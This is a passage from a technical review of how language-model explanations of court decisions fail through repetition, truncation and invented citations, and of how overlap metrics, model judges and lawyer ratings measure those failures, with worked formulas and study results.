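Removing loops does not necessarily improve the text. In *Long-Context Generation Is a Sampling Problem (When You Turn Up the Heat)* (November 2026), Roush, Nguyen and colleagues disabled the end token and forced models to write 16,000 tokens, about 30 times PredEx's output limit. At temperature 1, under top-p, min-p and three similar sampling rules, 95% to 100% of the texts ended in a loop. DRY reduced this to between 27% and 38%. The texts became more varied, but a model judge's quality scores changed by no more than 0.2 points on a ten-point scale,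 and not always upwards.

These loop rates are far higher than a lawyer should expect from a short explanation. When the researchers let the models stop and then prompted them to continue, the rate under top-p sampling fell from 95% to 50%. The finding about quality is more relevant to legal work, because if a model loops when it has run out of sound reasons, a repetition penalty will change what it writes without supplying those reasons.

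### Training a model not to repeat

Ordinary training doesn't specifically punish a wrong token that repeats earlier text. Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Text Degeneration with Unlikelihood Training*, found that 43% of the word sequences in a normally trained model's greedy output were repeats, compared with 0.5% in human text. They added a second term to the loss:

L = −log p(correct token) − α · Σ log(1 − p(c))

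The sum runs over the tokens *c* that have already appeared, except the correct next token, and α sets the strength of the penalty. When α is 1, a wrong repeated token adds 2.3 to the loss if the model gives it a probability of 0.9, but only 0.1 if the model gives it a probability of 0.1.

Exempting the correct token from the penalty is important for law because legal texts often need to repeat words. If the next word in the training text is a party's name that has already appeared ten times, the model is not penalised for predicting it again. The researchers also have a version that penalises repeated phrases in the model's own output. It has no correct text to compare with, so it would penalise a statutory phrase even when the repetition is proper.

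Xu and colleagues built artificial examples by repeating one sentence until it filled the model's input, then trained the model to make each copy less likely than the last. They mixed these examples with ordinary text so that the model could learn to distinguish loops from names and set phrases that recur for good reason. Wang and colleagues used preference training on their financial software system, pairing clean answers with copies that contained 2, 4, 8 or 16 repeats. The training reduced all three kinds of loop they had seen, while a presence penalty worked for only one. The training took 15 to 18 hours of graphics-processor time for each kind of loop.

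Training seems to suit legal text better than a blanket repetition penalty, because it can teach a model which repetitions are normal. But none of these studies tested this training on legal explanations.

### When the right words have to recur

A judgment may have to repeat the same party name, statutory phrase or section number dozens of times, and a synonym would often be wrong. A repetition penalty makes the model less likely to reuse these terms.

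Suppose a model is explaining an eviction under India's Transfer of Property Act. Section 106 covers notice to end a lease, and Section 107 covers how leases are made. The model has already cited Section 106 once and is now citing it again, having written "the notice required by Section 10". Llama 2 splits numbers into single digits, so the next token determines which section it cites. Say "6" has a raw score of 20 and "7" has a raw score of 16, and "7" has not yet appeared. Considering only these two tokens, the model gives "6" a probability of about 98%.

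A repetition penalty of θ = 1.3 divides the score of "6" by 1.3, which brings it down to 15.4. The score of "7" stays at 16, and greedy decoding now writes "Section 107". In general, if the right token has a positive score *z* and leads an unpenalised rival by a gap *g*, the penalty produces the wrong token when

g < z · (1 − 1/θ)

Here the gap is 4 and the right-hand side is 4.6. At θ = 1.1 the right-hand side would be only 1.8, and the model would still cite the correct section. The wrong citation would be hard to catch because a database lookup would confirm that Section 107 exists.

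The scores in this example are invented, and nobody has measured how often a penalty changes section numbers in legal explanations. The mechanism, however, is well tested. Hollows found that the condition predicted almost perfectly when a penalty would change a token in computer code. In a test with 200 specifications for JSON, a strict data format that requires repeated punctuation, the share of valid outputs fell from 97% without a penalty to 95.5% at θ = 1.1 and 23% at θ = 1.3. Hollows also shows that the same θ affects some models more strongly than others, so a setting that is safe for one may not be safe for another.

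DRY can cause the same error, and consistent drafting makes it more likely. If only the last four tokens ("by", "Section", "1", "0") match the earlier citation, DRY subtracts 2.45 points and "6" still scores higher than "7". If the model has repeated all of "the notice required by Section 10", seven tokens match and DRY subtracts 13.1, which lowers the score of "6" to 6.9, far below that of "7". The same problem would arise when an explanation repeats a long quotation from a statute.

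Chen and Wang measured the effect on exact copying, again not in law. Two models succeeded in 126 and 120 of 160 attempts with their recommended settings, but in only 29 and 17 with DRY. With the researchers' own count-based penalty instead of DRY, the models succeeded in 76 and 62. DRY also lowered accuracy on mathematics problems by 2.5 to 14.2 points, because derivations reuse the same expressions. Weidmann and colleagues had found no such loss on a model with 70 billion weights, so smaller models may lose more accuracy. The copying results are a strong reason not to leave DRY on by default in a small legal model.

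### Detecting a loop

A developer can avoid these side effects by leaving the penalties off and checking the finished text for loops. Chen and Wang's detector looks for a span of four or more tokens that occurs at least five times in a row and covers at least 60 tokens in total. In their tests of LoopGuard, Xu and colleagues counted a text as looping if it used few different tokens, compressed unusually well and ran almost to the output limit. The simplest check is rep-n, which averages 0.5% for four-word sequences in the human-written court opinions that Li and colleagues used.

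Small changes can hide a loop from such checks. If a model writes "The notice was valid" ten times, rep-4 is 89%, counted in words without punctuation. If each copy is on its own numbered line, as in the output about the upheld order, the changing numbers interrupt the repeated sequences and rep-4 drops to 19%. Chen and Wang's detector would miss the numbered version, because no span is immediately followed by an exact copy of itself. Removing line numbers before the check solves this.

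Proper legal repetition can score worse on rep-4 than a loop. A judgment that decides six tenants' appeals together might use the same sentence for each, changing only the name: "The appeal of Rao is dismissed because the notice complied with Section 106 of the Transfer of Property Act." With a different one-word name in each sentence, the passage has a rep-4 of 65%, more than three times the score of the numbered loop. Yet every sentence is necessary, because each tenant needs a decision.

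A better check looks at what changes between the copies. In the loop, only the line numbers change, whereas in the judgment each sentence names another party, whom the software can look up in the case file. This check can fail, since a looping model might also give the same unsupported reason for each name in a list. A detector should therefore mark the passage for a reader and leave the text in place. Automatically deleting later repeats, as PredEx did, could keep the decision on the first tenant's appeal and remove the other five.

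## Why automatic scores miss these failures

A simple detector can find most loops, but the studies of the Indian court models mainly report how closely a generated explanation resembles a reference. ROUGE, BLEU and BERTScore all measure this resemblance. They are cheap to run and need no lawyer once the references exist. But changing one word can reverse the meaning of a legal sentence while barely changing these scores.

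### How the scores work

ROUGE-N compares sequences of *n* words. A sequence *g* earns credit only up to the number of times it occurs in the reference, a rule known as clipping:

matches = Σ_g min(count of g in the generated text, count of g in the reference)

recall = matches / number of n-word sequences in the reference

precision = matches / number of n-word sequences in the generated text

F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall)

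ROUGE began as a recall score for summaries, but many papers now report F1.

BLEU comes from machine translation and is based on precision. It combines the clipped precision for sequences of one, two, three and four words, p₁ to p₄. A very short text could have perfect precision, so BLEU also applies a brevity penalty, BP. If *c* is the length of the generated text and *r* the length of the reference, then

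BLEU = BP · (p₁ · p₂ · p₃ · p₄)^(1/4)

BP = 1 if c ≥ r, and BP = exp(1 − r/c) if c < r

BERTScore compares token vectors instead of words. The software measures the cosine similarity of each pair of tokens, one from each text, which is 1 when their vectors point in the same direction. With *m* reference tokens *x* and *k* generated tokens *y*,

recall = (1/m) · Σ_i max_j cos(x_i, y_j)

precision = (1/k) · Σ_j max_i cos(x_i, y_j)

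and BERTScore is the F1 of the two. In words, each token finds its most similar partner in the other text, and the software averages those similarities.

None of these formulas has a term for the case file, the statute or the cited precedent, so an invented authority can lower the score only by making the wording less like the reference text.

### Five versions of one sentence

Suppose the reference for the sugar case contains this 16-word sentence: "The workmen are unsecured creditors and their rights cannot prevail over the rights of the pawnee." The pawnee is the bank, which holds the sugar as security. The table gives scores, which ignore capitals and punctuation, for five sentences a model might write instead.

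| Generated text | ROUGE-1 F1 | ROUGE-2 F1 | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same sentence with "secured" in place of "unsecured" | 0.94 | 0.87 | 0.82 |
| The same sentence plus "as held in Tarapore Tenants v Quillon Estates" | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.64 |
| The first eight words only | 0.67 | 0.64 | 0.37 |
| The whole sentence written twice | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.47 |
| "A pledgee ranks ahead of employees who hold no security" | 0.08 | 0 | 0 |

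Changing "unsecured" to "secured" reverses the workmen's legal position, yet 15 of the 16 words still match the reference. The base Llama 2 model made this mistake in its answer on the sugar case. Adding the invented *Tarapore* case lowers the score more, but only because it adds eight words that are not in the reference, and eight harmless words would lower it just as much.

The eight-word version stops at "their rights", before the rule. All its words match, so its precision is 1, but its recall is 0.5. The doubled sentence has a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 1. Both have an F1 of 0.67, so a reader who sees only that number can't tell truncation from repetition. Papers could avoid this by reporting precision and recall separately. Recall alone wouldn't be enough, because the doubled sentence would get a perfect score.

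A lawyer could use only the last version as it stands. "Pledgee" is another word for "pawnee", and the sentence states the same priority as the reference. But the two share only the word "of", so the sentence's F1 is 2 × 1 / (10 + 16), or 0.08.

Overlap metrics penalize long loops, but papers usually report an average over a whole test set, which hides most of the penalty. If a model writes the whole reference *k* times, ROUGE-1 falls to 2/(k + 1), which is 0.17 for eleven copies. If 5% of explanations loop and score 0.17 instead of 0.50, the average falls only from 0.50 to 0.48. For PredEx, even this small signal is unreliable, because the researchers deleted repetitions before scoring.

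### Why BERTScore barely penalizes a repeat

BERTScore has no clipping. Any number of generated tokens can match the same reference token, and each earns full credit.

If each word in the doubled sentence were one token whose vector did not depend on context, every word in the second copy would have an identical partner in the reference, so precision would stay at 1. Recall would also be 1, because the first copy already covers the whole reference. The score would therefore be 1 however many times the sentence was repeated. Real BERT vectors do depend on context, so the later copies match a little less well and the score dips slightly.

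Truncation lowers BERTScore less than it lowers ROUGE. Suppose a model reproduces the first eight words of a 16-word reference and then stops. BERTScore still matches each of the eight missing words to the closest word in the output. If those matches have an average similarity of 0.6, an invented but plausible figure, recall is 0.8 and BERTScore is 0.89, compared with 0.67 for ROUGE-1.

Words with opposite meanings often occur in similar sentences, so their vectors can be similar. If "secured" and "unsecured" have a similarity of 0.8, the sentence that reverses the law scores 0.99.

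Scoring software may also miss the end of a long explanation. Many BERT-type models accept at most 512 tokens, and common scoring programs cut off the rest. A repetition loop that begins after that point does not affect the score.

### What six Indian models can and cannot prove

If an automatic score measured quality, it should put models in roughly the same order as an expert does. The scores and ratings in *NyayaAnumana & INLegalLlama* allow a rough test. Spearman's rank correlation, ρ, is 1 when two orders are identical, −1 when one is the reverse of the other, and around 0 when they are unrelated. For *n* models without ties,

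ρ = 1 − 6 · Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where *d* is the difference between a model's two ranks. For the six models with PredEx ratings, Σd² is 8 for ROUGE-1, so ρ is about 0.77. For BERTScore Σd² is 30, so ρ is only about 0.14. The other five metrics lie between them: BLEU and METEOR have 0.60, ROUGE-2 and BLANC 0.31, and ROUGE-L 0.20.

ROUGE-1's high correlation of 0.77 is weak evidence because it comes from only six models. Of the 720 ways to order six models, 37 (5.1%) would give a correlation at least that high by chance. Testing seven metrics makes it more likely that at least one would do this well by chance. Four of the six models are also versions of the same model, Llama 2, and the ratings cover only 50 cases.

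The ILDC ratings are even less stable. With the means as printed, the correlation is 0.60 for ROUGE-1 and 0.37 for BERTScore. As described earlier, one of the tables probably has two model names switched. Swapping their means raises the correlations to 0.77 and 0.71, so a single labelling error can determine whether BERTScore looks weak or good.

These correlations also compare averages for whole models, so even a perfect correlation would not show that the metric could identify the one explanation in a hundred that cites an invented precedent.

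### Korean fire-safety law

*Beyond Case Law* (Chae, Yeom and colleagues, 2026), a study of statutes, provides stronger evidence against overlap metrics. It used 876 questions that people had put to South Korea's National Fire Agency, with the agency's official answers as references. Five models answered the questions first without any documents and then with the legal provisions each answer depended on. GPT-4o graded each answer as correct or incorrect against the official one.

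| Model | ROUGE-1, without → with the provisions | BERTScore, without → with | Graded correct, without → with |
|---|---|---|---|
| HyperCLOVA 1.5B | 22.6 → 28.5 | 62.9 → 64.8 | 6.8% → 26.6% |
| Exaone 3.5 2.4B | 31.1 → 41.9 | 55.3 → 60.1 | 6.6% → 14.0% |
| Exaone 3.5 7.8B | 28.6 → 42.8 | 55.6 → 61.6 | 14.0% → 47.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 27.2 → 43.5 | 55.9 → 59.7 | 11.1% → 18.0% |
| GPT-4o | 20.9 → 28.6 | 59.7 → 66.3 | 24.5% → 59.0% |

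When the prompt included the provisions, Qwen3-8B had the highest ROUGE-1 score of the five models, yet fewer than one in five of its answers were correct. This is probably because a model can copy the wording of a provision, which the official answer also uses, and still apply it wrongly. GPT-4o's answers shared far fewer words with the official answers but were correct more than three times as often.

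Among the five models with the provisions, ROUGE-1 has a rank correlation of −0.3 with the share of correct answers, and BERTScore has 0.8. This is the opposite of the Indian result, but five models are too few to settle the question, as were six. Within each model, however, overlap and accuracy rose together. ROUGE may therefore be somewhat useful for comparing two versions of one model that write in a similar style, but much less useful for comparing different models.

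The accuracy figures rely on GPT-4o's grading, which is itself imperfect. Two of the researchers checked its grading of its own answers and agreed with 88.3% of the verdicts. They had no special legal expertise, but they had the official answers and the relevant provisions. Most of the disagreements were over correct answers that GPT-4o had marked wrong, so the true accuracy is probably somewhat higher. This error is far too small to explain Qwen3-8B's 18%.

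The same study shows that even an accuracy score can hide hallucination. Chae and colleagues had GPT-4o write multiple-choice questions from pairs of linked provisions, and kept 3,395 that they judged to require both. Qwen3-32B answered 86.1% correctly when given both provisions. When the researchers withheld one, the correct choice was that the question could not be answered, and the model chose it only 54.4% of the time. Continued pretraining on legal text improved accuracy with both provisions but made the model worse at recognising that one was missing, so a test that always supplies both would show only the improvement.

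### German exam solutions

The best evidence in favour of overlap comes from *BenGER* (Nagl, Mayrhofer and colleagues, 2026), which collected solutions to German law exam problems. Legally trained graders marked 45 of them, three for each of 15 problems: one by a person working alone, one by a person using AI, and one by a model. Each solution received three grades, given without knowing who or what had written it.

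ROUGE had a Pearson correlation of 0.68 with the average blind grade, BLEU 0.70 and METEOR 0.72. Pearson's correlation uses the scores themselves instead of ranks, and 1 means that the points lie exactly on a rising line. These correlations are substantial, and unlike the Indian ones, they concern individual texts. But ROUGE accounts for less than half the variation in grades (0.68² is 0.46), and with 45 solutions, the 95% confidence interval for its correlation runs from roughly 0.5 to 0.8.

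These results don't show whether ROUGE or BERTScore is the better metric. BERTScore was available only for the 15 solutions that models wrote, where its correlation was 0.59 and ROUGE's was 0.68. With 15 texts, the range for BERTScore's correlation is about 0.1 to 0.85, which is too wide for the difference to show which metric is better. MoverScore, another metric based on vectors, had the highest correlation in the comparison at 0.85, but on only 22 solutions.

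The result is also easier to achieve in this setting than it would be for court explanations:

- A German exam solution follows a fixed pattern. The writer states the legal question, defines the rule, applies it to the facts and draws a conclusion, so good solutions share much of their wording.
- The blind graders marked against a rubric based on the same reference solution that ROUGE used. Nagl and colleagues acknowledge that some correlation follows from this alone.
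- Longer solutions have more chances to cover the reference. Controlling for length weakened the correlation without removing it.

Word overlap may well have measured completeness here, since a solution that leaves out half the issues loses both marks and matching words. That would make ROUGE somewhat useful for detecting missing text, but it would not show that ROUGE can detect a reversed holding.

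The correlation is weaker on shorter legal answers. Nagl and colleagues also compared the metrics with a model judge's scores on much larger sets. ROUGE had a correlation of 0.52 with the judge on 6,959 model solutions to published exam problems, but 0.25 on 6,365 short answers on legal principles. Explanations of court decisions are usually longer than those short answers and less standardized than exam solutions, so neither figure applies to them directly.

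On the published exam problems, BERTScore ranked the 12 models almost exactly as the judge did, with a rank correlation of 0.97, but its correlation with the judge on individual solutions was only 0.37. A developer might reasonably use such a score to choose between models, but a lawyer should not use it to decide whether to trust a particular explanation.

### Scores that barely move

In some studies the automatic scores hardly differ between models. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 737 questions that required a written answer, and BERTScore ranged only from 0.699 to 0.717. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen2.5 72B both scored 0.712, although two model judges gave Gemini an average correctness score of 0.447 and Qwen 0.340. The small differences in BERTScore contain some information, since they rank the models in roughly the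 same order as correctness does (rank correlation of about 0.68), but a reader couldn't tell from a score of 0.712 whether a model's answers were good.

*Assessing the Reliability of Large Language Models in the Bengali Legal Context* (Aftahee, Farhad and colleagues, 2025) compared four models' answers with lawyers' replies in a Bangladeshi Facebook group. Scores on ROUGE-1, which counts matching words, were between 0 and 0.0033. The researchers attribute the low overlap to style, because the models wrote structured answers and the lawyers informal comments. That can't be the whole explanation, since METEOR, which also counts matching words, was above 0.30 for every model. A software fault is more likely. A widely used ROUGE program keeps only Latin letters and digits by default, which would delete nearly all the Bengali text before counting. Anyone who uses these metrics outside English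 should first check that a text scores 1 against itself.

### How researchers prompt a model judge

These weaknesses have led researchers to use language models as judges instead. A model judge can recognise a paraphrase and detect that the word "secured" changes the legal meaning, but its reliability depends heavily on its instructions and the material it receives.

With the simplest prompt, the grading model gives one verdict on the whole answer. Chae and colleagues gave GPT-4o the question, the official answer and the model's answer, and told it to reply with 1 if the model's answer was factually correct and sufficiently comprehensive, and 0 otherwise. These scores are easy to count, but a 0 doesn't show why the answer was marked down. GPT-4o sometimes marked an answer wrong because it was more specific than a brief official answer, and sometimes accepted a vague answer that omitted a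 government body it should have named.

BenGER uses a marking scheme in which the judge, GPT-5.4-mini, scores answers out of 100 on ten criteria. Reaching the right result is worth 20 points, knowledge of the law 15, application to the facts 15 and the choice of legal basis 10. Formal matters, including the form of citations, are worth only 2. Under its prompt, the judge should accept well-argued alternatives to the reference solution and not penalize the same mistake twice. This scheme suits an exam, but a single invented precedent in a court document may matter more than everything the document gets right.

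A third approach splits the answer into separate statements. Enguehard, Van Ermengem and colleagues (2025), in *LeMAJ (Legal LLM-as-a-Judge)*, developed it for questions about contracts after asking four lawyers how they review another lawyer's work. The lawyers tended to compare each statement with the contract and then look for omissions. LeMAJ's judge does the same. It receives the contract, labels each statement as correct, incorrect or irrelevant, and adds any important point that is missing. The scores are

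correctness = correct / (correct + incorrect)

precision = correct / (correct + irrelevant)

recall = correct / (correct + missing)

and the F1 of precision and recall serves as the relevance score. In one example, an answer about payment terms contained two correct statements and one irrelevant one, and omitted the supplier's right to suspend services for late payment. Its correctness is 1, while its precision, recall and relevance are all 0.67. The contract allows the judge to find the omission without a reference answer.

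Manrique and colleagues used GPT-5.4 to judge the models' answers against expert answers. GPT-5.4 first broke each expert answer into individual ideas and marked the essential ones. It then checked which ideas each model had covered or contradicted, classified every cited legal provision as correct, wrong or nonexistent, and gave a score from 1 to 5. The researchers removed clues to which model had written each answer.

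### How well judges agree with lawyers

Comparisons between studies need care, because they use different statistics. Cohen's kappa, κ, is agreement corrected for chance. If two graders agree on a share *a* of cases and would agree on a share *e* by luck, then

κ = (a − e) / (1 − e)

The weighted version in the Colombian study also counts a large disagreement more heavily than a small one.

| Judge and material | Comparison | Agreement |
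|---|---|---|
| LeMAJ, company's own contract questions | Lawyers' scores for correctness | Pearson 0.26 |
| LeMAJ, company's own contract questions | Lawyers' scores for relevance | Pearson 0.37 |
| LeMAJ, public contracts | Lawyers' scores for correctness | Pearson 0.70 |
| LeMAJ, public contracts | Lawyers' scores for relevance | Pearson 0.35 |
| BenGER, exam solutions | Average of three blind grades | Pearson 0.76 |
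| Colombian benchmark, written answers | Legal team's scores from 1 to 5 | Weighted κ 0.635 |

LeMAJ did better than the overlap metrics in every comparison. ROUGE-1's correlations with the lawyers' scores ranged from 0.10 to 0.21, and BERTScore's from 0.06 to 0.17. Prompt design also made a large difference. Ready-made judge prompts on the same model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, had correlations between −0.13 and 0.08.

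The 0.70 correlation may overstate how well LeMAJ finds natural errors. Nearly all the answers about the public contracts were correct, so the team added 20 wrong or partly wrong ones by hand to a set of 150, and these deliberate errors may be easier to find. On the company's own data, the correlation was 0.26. LeMAJ's rounded correctness score matched the lawyers' in 95% of those cases, but more than 90% of the answers were fully correct, so a judge that marked every answer correct would have done almost as well.

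Several of the researchers work for Robin AI, a legal technology company, and they propose using LeMAJ to decide which answers a lawyer does not need to review. They estimate that this would save up to 50% of review time on the company's data. The time saved does not measure how many wrong answers would go unreviewed, and a correlation of 0.26 is a weak basis for skipping review.

BenGER's judge had the highest correlation with human graders, but it did worse on model-written text, which is the kind that matters here. Its correlation with the blind grades was 0.76 on solutions that people had written, alone or with AI, and 0.64 on solutions by models. Nagl and colleagues also tested whether the judge could replace a human reviewer, by comparing how closely the judge and that reviewer each matched the other reviewers' grades. The judge passed against three of five reviewers on the human-written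 solutions and against none on the model-written ones. Five other judges also did worse on model-written text. The samples are small, but the drop across all six judges gives good reason not to assume that a judge validated on human writing will work on generated explanations.

In the Bengali study, the AI judge and the lawyers disagreed about which model was best. Gemini 2.5 Pro graded the answers for factual accuracy, completeness, conciseness and clarity. It gave Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash the highest average, 3.77, followed by OpenAI's GPT-4.1 Mini with 3.61, DeepSeek R1 with 3.27 and Llama 3 70B with 3.18. Three licensed Bangladeshi lawyers considered GPT-4.1 Mini significantly better, a difference that the AI judge did not find. Gemini 2.5 Pro is also a Google model and may have favoured a related one, though a comparison of four models can't establish that. Aftahee and colleagues also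 warn that well-structured answers contained fabricated case citations and wrong procedures, so averaging clarity with accuracy could give a dangerous answer a respectable score.

The Colombian benchmark, from October 2026, has the most detailed check. A legal expert, with two students who looked up each cited provision, scored 323 answers without seeing the judge's scores. The judge was within one point of the legal team in 83% of cases, and its ranking of the 15 models correlated with theirs at 0.88. But it was stricter, with an average score of 2.32 against the team's 2.85. It rated 8.8% of the answers useful to a practising lawyer, while the team rated 41.8% useful. This judge is good enough to compare models, but its scores are a poor estimate of how many answers a lawyer could use.

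Answer length can also affect a judge's scores. In the Colombian study, models that wrote longer answers had higher correctness scores, with a rank correlation of 0.78. The stronger models may have included more correct points, but longer answers are also more likely to receive credit when a judge gives it for each idea covered.

Judging only whether an answer addresses the question barely helped identify correct answers. Over 11,055 Colombian answers, relevance had a rank correlation of 0.08 with correctness. The models nearly always stayed on topic, even when they were wrong.

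### What a judge can detect without the sources

Repetition is the easiest of the three failures to detect because the evidence is in the text, but the judge still needs an instruction to penalize it. Under LeMAJ's formulas, repetition could raise a score. Suppose an answer makes two correct statements and misses one, which gives a recall of 0.67. If it makes each correct statement five times and the judge counts every copy, recall rises to 10/11, or 0.91. A developer can prevent this by merging duplicates before counting. In the study by Roush and colleagues described earlier, removing loops hardly changed a model judge's quality scores, so a judge's overall score can't be relied on to detect loops.

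An LLM judge can detect truncation from the text alone when the explanation stops mid-sentence or has no conclusion. If the text stops after a complete sentence, as in the landlord example, the judge needs a reference explanation or the source to notice that an exception is missing. It cannot detect input truncation from the output, and if it receives the same shortened court judgment as the fine-tuned model, it will lack the same facts. The Colombian study could not test any of this because its researchers set no output limit.

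Hallucination is the failure that a judge without sources is most likely to miss. Such a judge can notice that an explanation contradicts itself or the reference, but if the explanation cites a case that the reference does not mention, it has to decide from memory whether the case exists and supports the claim. BenGER's prompt forbids outside sources. Chen's tests, described earlier, found that even the best models were very poor at recalling American case citations, so a judge's memory is a weak check on precedents. The judge may also share false memories with the model that wrote the explanation if the two are the same model or closely related.

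The Colombian results on citations look more encouraging. On answers that cited a provision, the judge's warnings about wrong or invented citations agreed with the legal team in 91% of cases. In every disagreement, the judge had missed a bad citation. But the judge had expert reference answers, which a lawyer with a new case does not have, and the test covered numbered provisions, which models reproduce more accurately than precedents. Of 5,140 cited provisions, the judge classified 53.2% as correct, 45.2% as wrong and 1.6% as nonexistent. It gave the highest share of correct citations, 90.3%, to GPT-5.4, which was also the model acting as judge. GPT-5.4 gave its own answers lower overall scores than the legal team did, which is evidence against simple favouritism, but a model that gets an article wrong when it answers may make the same mistake when it checks.

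With the text of the cited authorities, the judge becomes a citation checker like those described earlier, with the error rates reported there. It also needs the complete case file to find an invented payment or a misattributed argument.

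## How lawyers rate generated explanations

A lawyer with the case file and a legal database can check an explanation in ways that a model judge without sources can't. But researchers usually ask lawyers for scores on a short scale, and a failure that the scale doesn't cover may not appear in the results.

### What each form of rating records

| Form of rating | Invented or misused authority | Truncation | Repetition |
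|---|---|---|---|
| One overall score, 1 to 5 | Can lower the score, but has no record of its own | Same | Same |
| Clarity and linking, 1 to 5 each | Not covered | Can lower linking if the conclusion is missing | Can lower clarity |
| Fit with the predicted statute, 0 to 4 | Not covered | An empty answer gets 0, but a cut after the main reason may cost nothing | Not covered |
| Itemized rubric | Recorded only if an item asks about it | Missing points lose marks | Usually costs nothing |
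| Marking each error | Recorded if the rater looks up the source | Recorded if the list of errors includes it | Recorded if the list of errors includes it |

The overall score is the quickest rating to give but the hardest to interpret. On the scale Nigam and colleagues used for PredEx, a 3 could mean a vague explanation, a good one that the output limit cut short, or a good one with an invented precedent.

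Nigam, Deroy and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Legal Judgement Prediction in a Realistic Scenario*, had three legal experts rate 25 explanations that GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote for Indian Supreme Court cases. The experts scored clarity, meaning how coherent and easy to follow the reasons were, and linking, meaning how well the reasons led to the outcome. When the prompt contained only the facts, clarity averaged 3.13 and linking 3.66. When it also contained statutes, precedents, lower-court rulings, the lawyers' arguments and an instruction to think step by step, clarity averaged 3.73 and linking 4.27.

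Those averages probably come from very few texts. The study compared six kinds of prompt, and all twelve averages are a whole number divided by 15, apart from rounding. Three experts rating five explanations per prompt would produce this pattern. If so, each improvement is a total of nine points across 15 ratings.

Neither scale measures whether the law in an explanation is real. A model might write, "The tenant's appeal fails because oral notice is enough, as this Court held in *Tarapore Tenants v. Quillon Estates*, and the landlord gave oral notice." A rater could give this sentence 5 on both scales because it is clear and its reason leads directly to the outcome, even though the case does not exist.

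*Vichara* (Nair and Anish, 2026) added a third score, for usefulness to a legal practitioner. Three advocates rated 25 explanations from each of four models, and GPT-4o mini averaged 4.96 out of 5 for linking, three points short of a perfect total over 75 ratings. The advocates' instructions, printed in full in the paper, do not mention checking citations. *NyayaRAG* (Nigam and colleagues) came closer to such a check with a separate score from 1 to 10 for factual accuracy, but a high average could still include a few explanations with invented law.

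An average score can hide wide variation between explanations, as *PROSLEX* (Adhikary, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) shows. Models read the facts of Indian criminal cases, predicted which of seven sections of the penal code applied, and gave reasons. Legal experts scored how well the reasons supported the predicted section, from 0 to 4. Llama 3.1 70B averaged 3.16, close to the 3 that means "mostly aligned", but only one of its 49 explanations received a 3. Thirty-eight received a 4 and ten received a 0, including some cases in which the model had written no explanation. Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 3.51, with six zeros.

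The scale also measures fit with the predicted section, so a neat argument for the wrong section could score 4. Some of the printed scores are hard to understand. Section 201 covers making evidence of a crime disappear, yet a passage about compensation for land received a 4 under that section, while one about a severed head being handed to the accused received a 0. Someone may have swapped the two scores, and a second rater's scores would have helped to reveal a mistake like this.

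An itemized rubric lists what a good answer to one particular case should contain. Lee, On and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Legal Reasoning Traces with Legal Issue Tree Rubrics*, used a language model to extract the disputed issues from Korean judgments, and corrected the results by hand for the test cases. With *N* issues below the main claim, an answer earns

score = 5 · (1 if the final order is right, otherwise 0) + 2 · (issues covered) / N + 3 · (issues covered and decided correctly) / N

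Suppose an eviction case has four issues, and the output limit cuts off an otherwise correct answer after two. The answer scores 5 + 1 + 1.5 = 7.5 out of 10. The missing reasoning lowers the score, but the rubric doesn't record why it is missing. Repeating an issue or inventing a precedent does not lower the score.

Lee and colleagues deliberately left citations out because comparing an answer's citations with the judgment's would often have marked good citations as wrong. They had found at least 25 Supreme Court decisions that stood for the same rule, while each judgment cited only one or two of them. Korean judgments are also not freely available for checking.

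The experts who wrote the rubrics for *PRBench* (2025) weighted each item from −10 to 10, so they could deduct points for a false citation. Other points can still outweigh the deduction. An answer that earns 60 points and loses 10 for an invented case scores higher than one that earns 45 with no invented cases. In *Grading Open-Text Legal Answers, from Law School Exams to Trustworthy Rubric Judges*, Nagl (2026) therefore recommends deciding in advance which errors are serious enough to limit the grade. He cites a Polish exam committee that failed three model-written judgments for such errors, although a model judge using the committee's criteria gave them 85 to 90 points out of 100.

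Lawyers may rank texts better when they compare two at a time. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had practising attorneys judge answers to 30 legal tasks, written at three levels of quality. The attorneys' pairwise choices had an average rank correlation of 0.91 with the intended order, compared with 0.15 for their rubric scores. The researchers created the levels through prompting, so differences between real answers may be less uniform. A choice between two answers also doesn't show whether both contain invented law.

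Marking individual errors gives the most information. For *Place Matters* (2025), two qualified lawyers looked up each source a model had cited, compared it with the model's summary, and labelled hallucinations as major or minor. Choi and colleagues also counted false authorities separately from the exam grade. With this method, raters find only the kinds of error on their list, so a list for generated explanations needs to include truncation and repetition.

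### How much lawyers agree

Raters differ in severity and in what they notice. Weighted kappa compares their disagreement with what chance would produce:

κ_w = 1 − D_observed / D_expected

With quadratic weights, *D* is the average squared gap between two scores, so a gap of one point counts as 1 and a gap of four points counts as 16. Suppose two lawyers rate ten explanations:

| Explanation | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
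|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lawyer A | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Lawyer B | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 4 |

A and B agree on six explanations and differ by one point on four, so D_observed is 0.4. Pairing each of A's scores with each of B's gives 100 pairs with an average squared gap of 1.7, which is D_expected. Weighted kappa is 1 − 0.4/1.7, or 0.76. Ordinary kappa, which treats a one-point gap as a complete disagreement, is 0.44.

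Now suppose B looks up the precedent in explanation 9, finds it doesn't exist, and gives the explanation a 1 instead of a 5. D_observed rises to 2.0 and D_expected to 2.1, so weighted kappa falls to 0.05. This one careful check makes the ratings look almost random, and averaging the two scores would still give the explanation a passable 3. If neither lawyer had looked up the case, both would have given the explanation a 5.

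Krippendorff's alpha also divides observed by expected disagreement, but it pools all the raters' scores to estimate the disagreement expected by chance. It can handle more than two raters and missing ratings. For the ten original pairs it is 0.78, and Lee and colleagues cite 0.67 as the usual minimum. Fleiss' kappa also handles several raters, but *Unjamming Deferrals* (2026), a study of a chatbot for student policy questions, points out that it gives no credit for ratings that are close but not identical.

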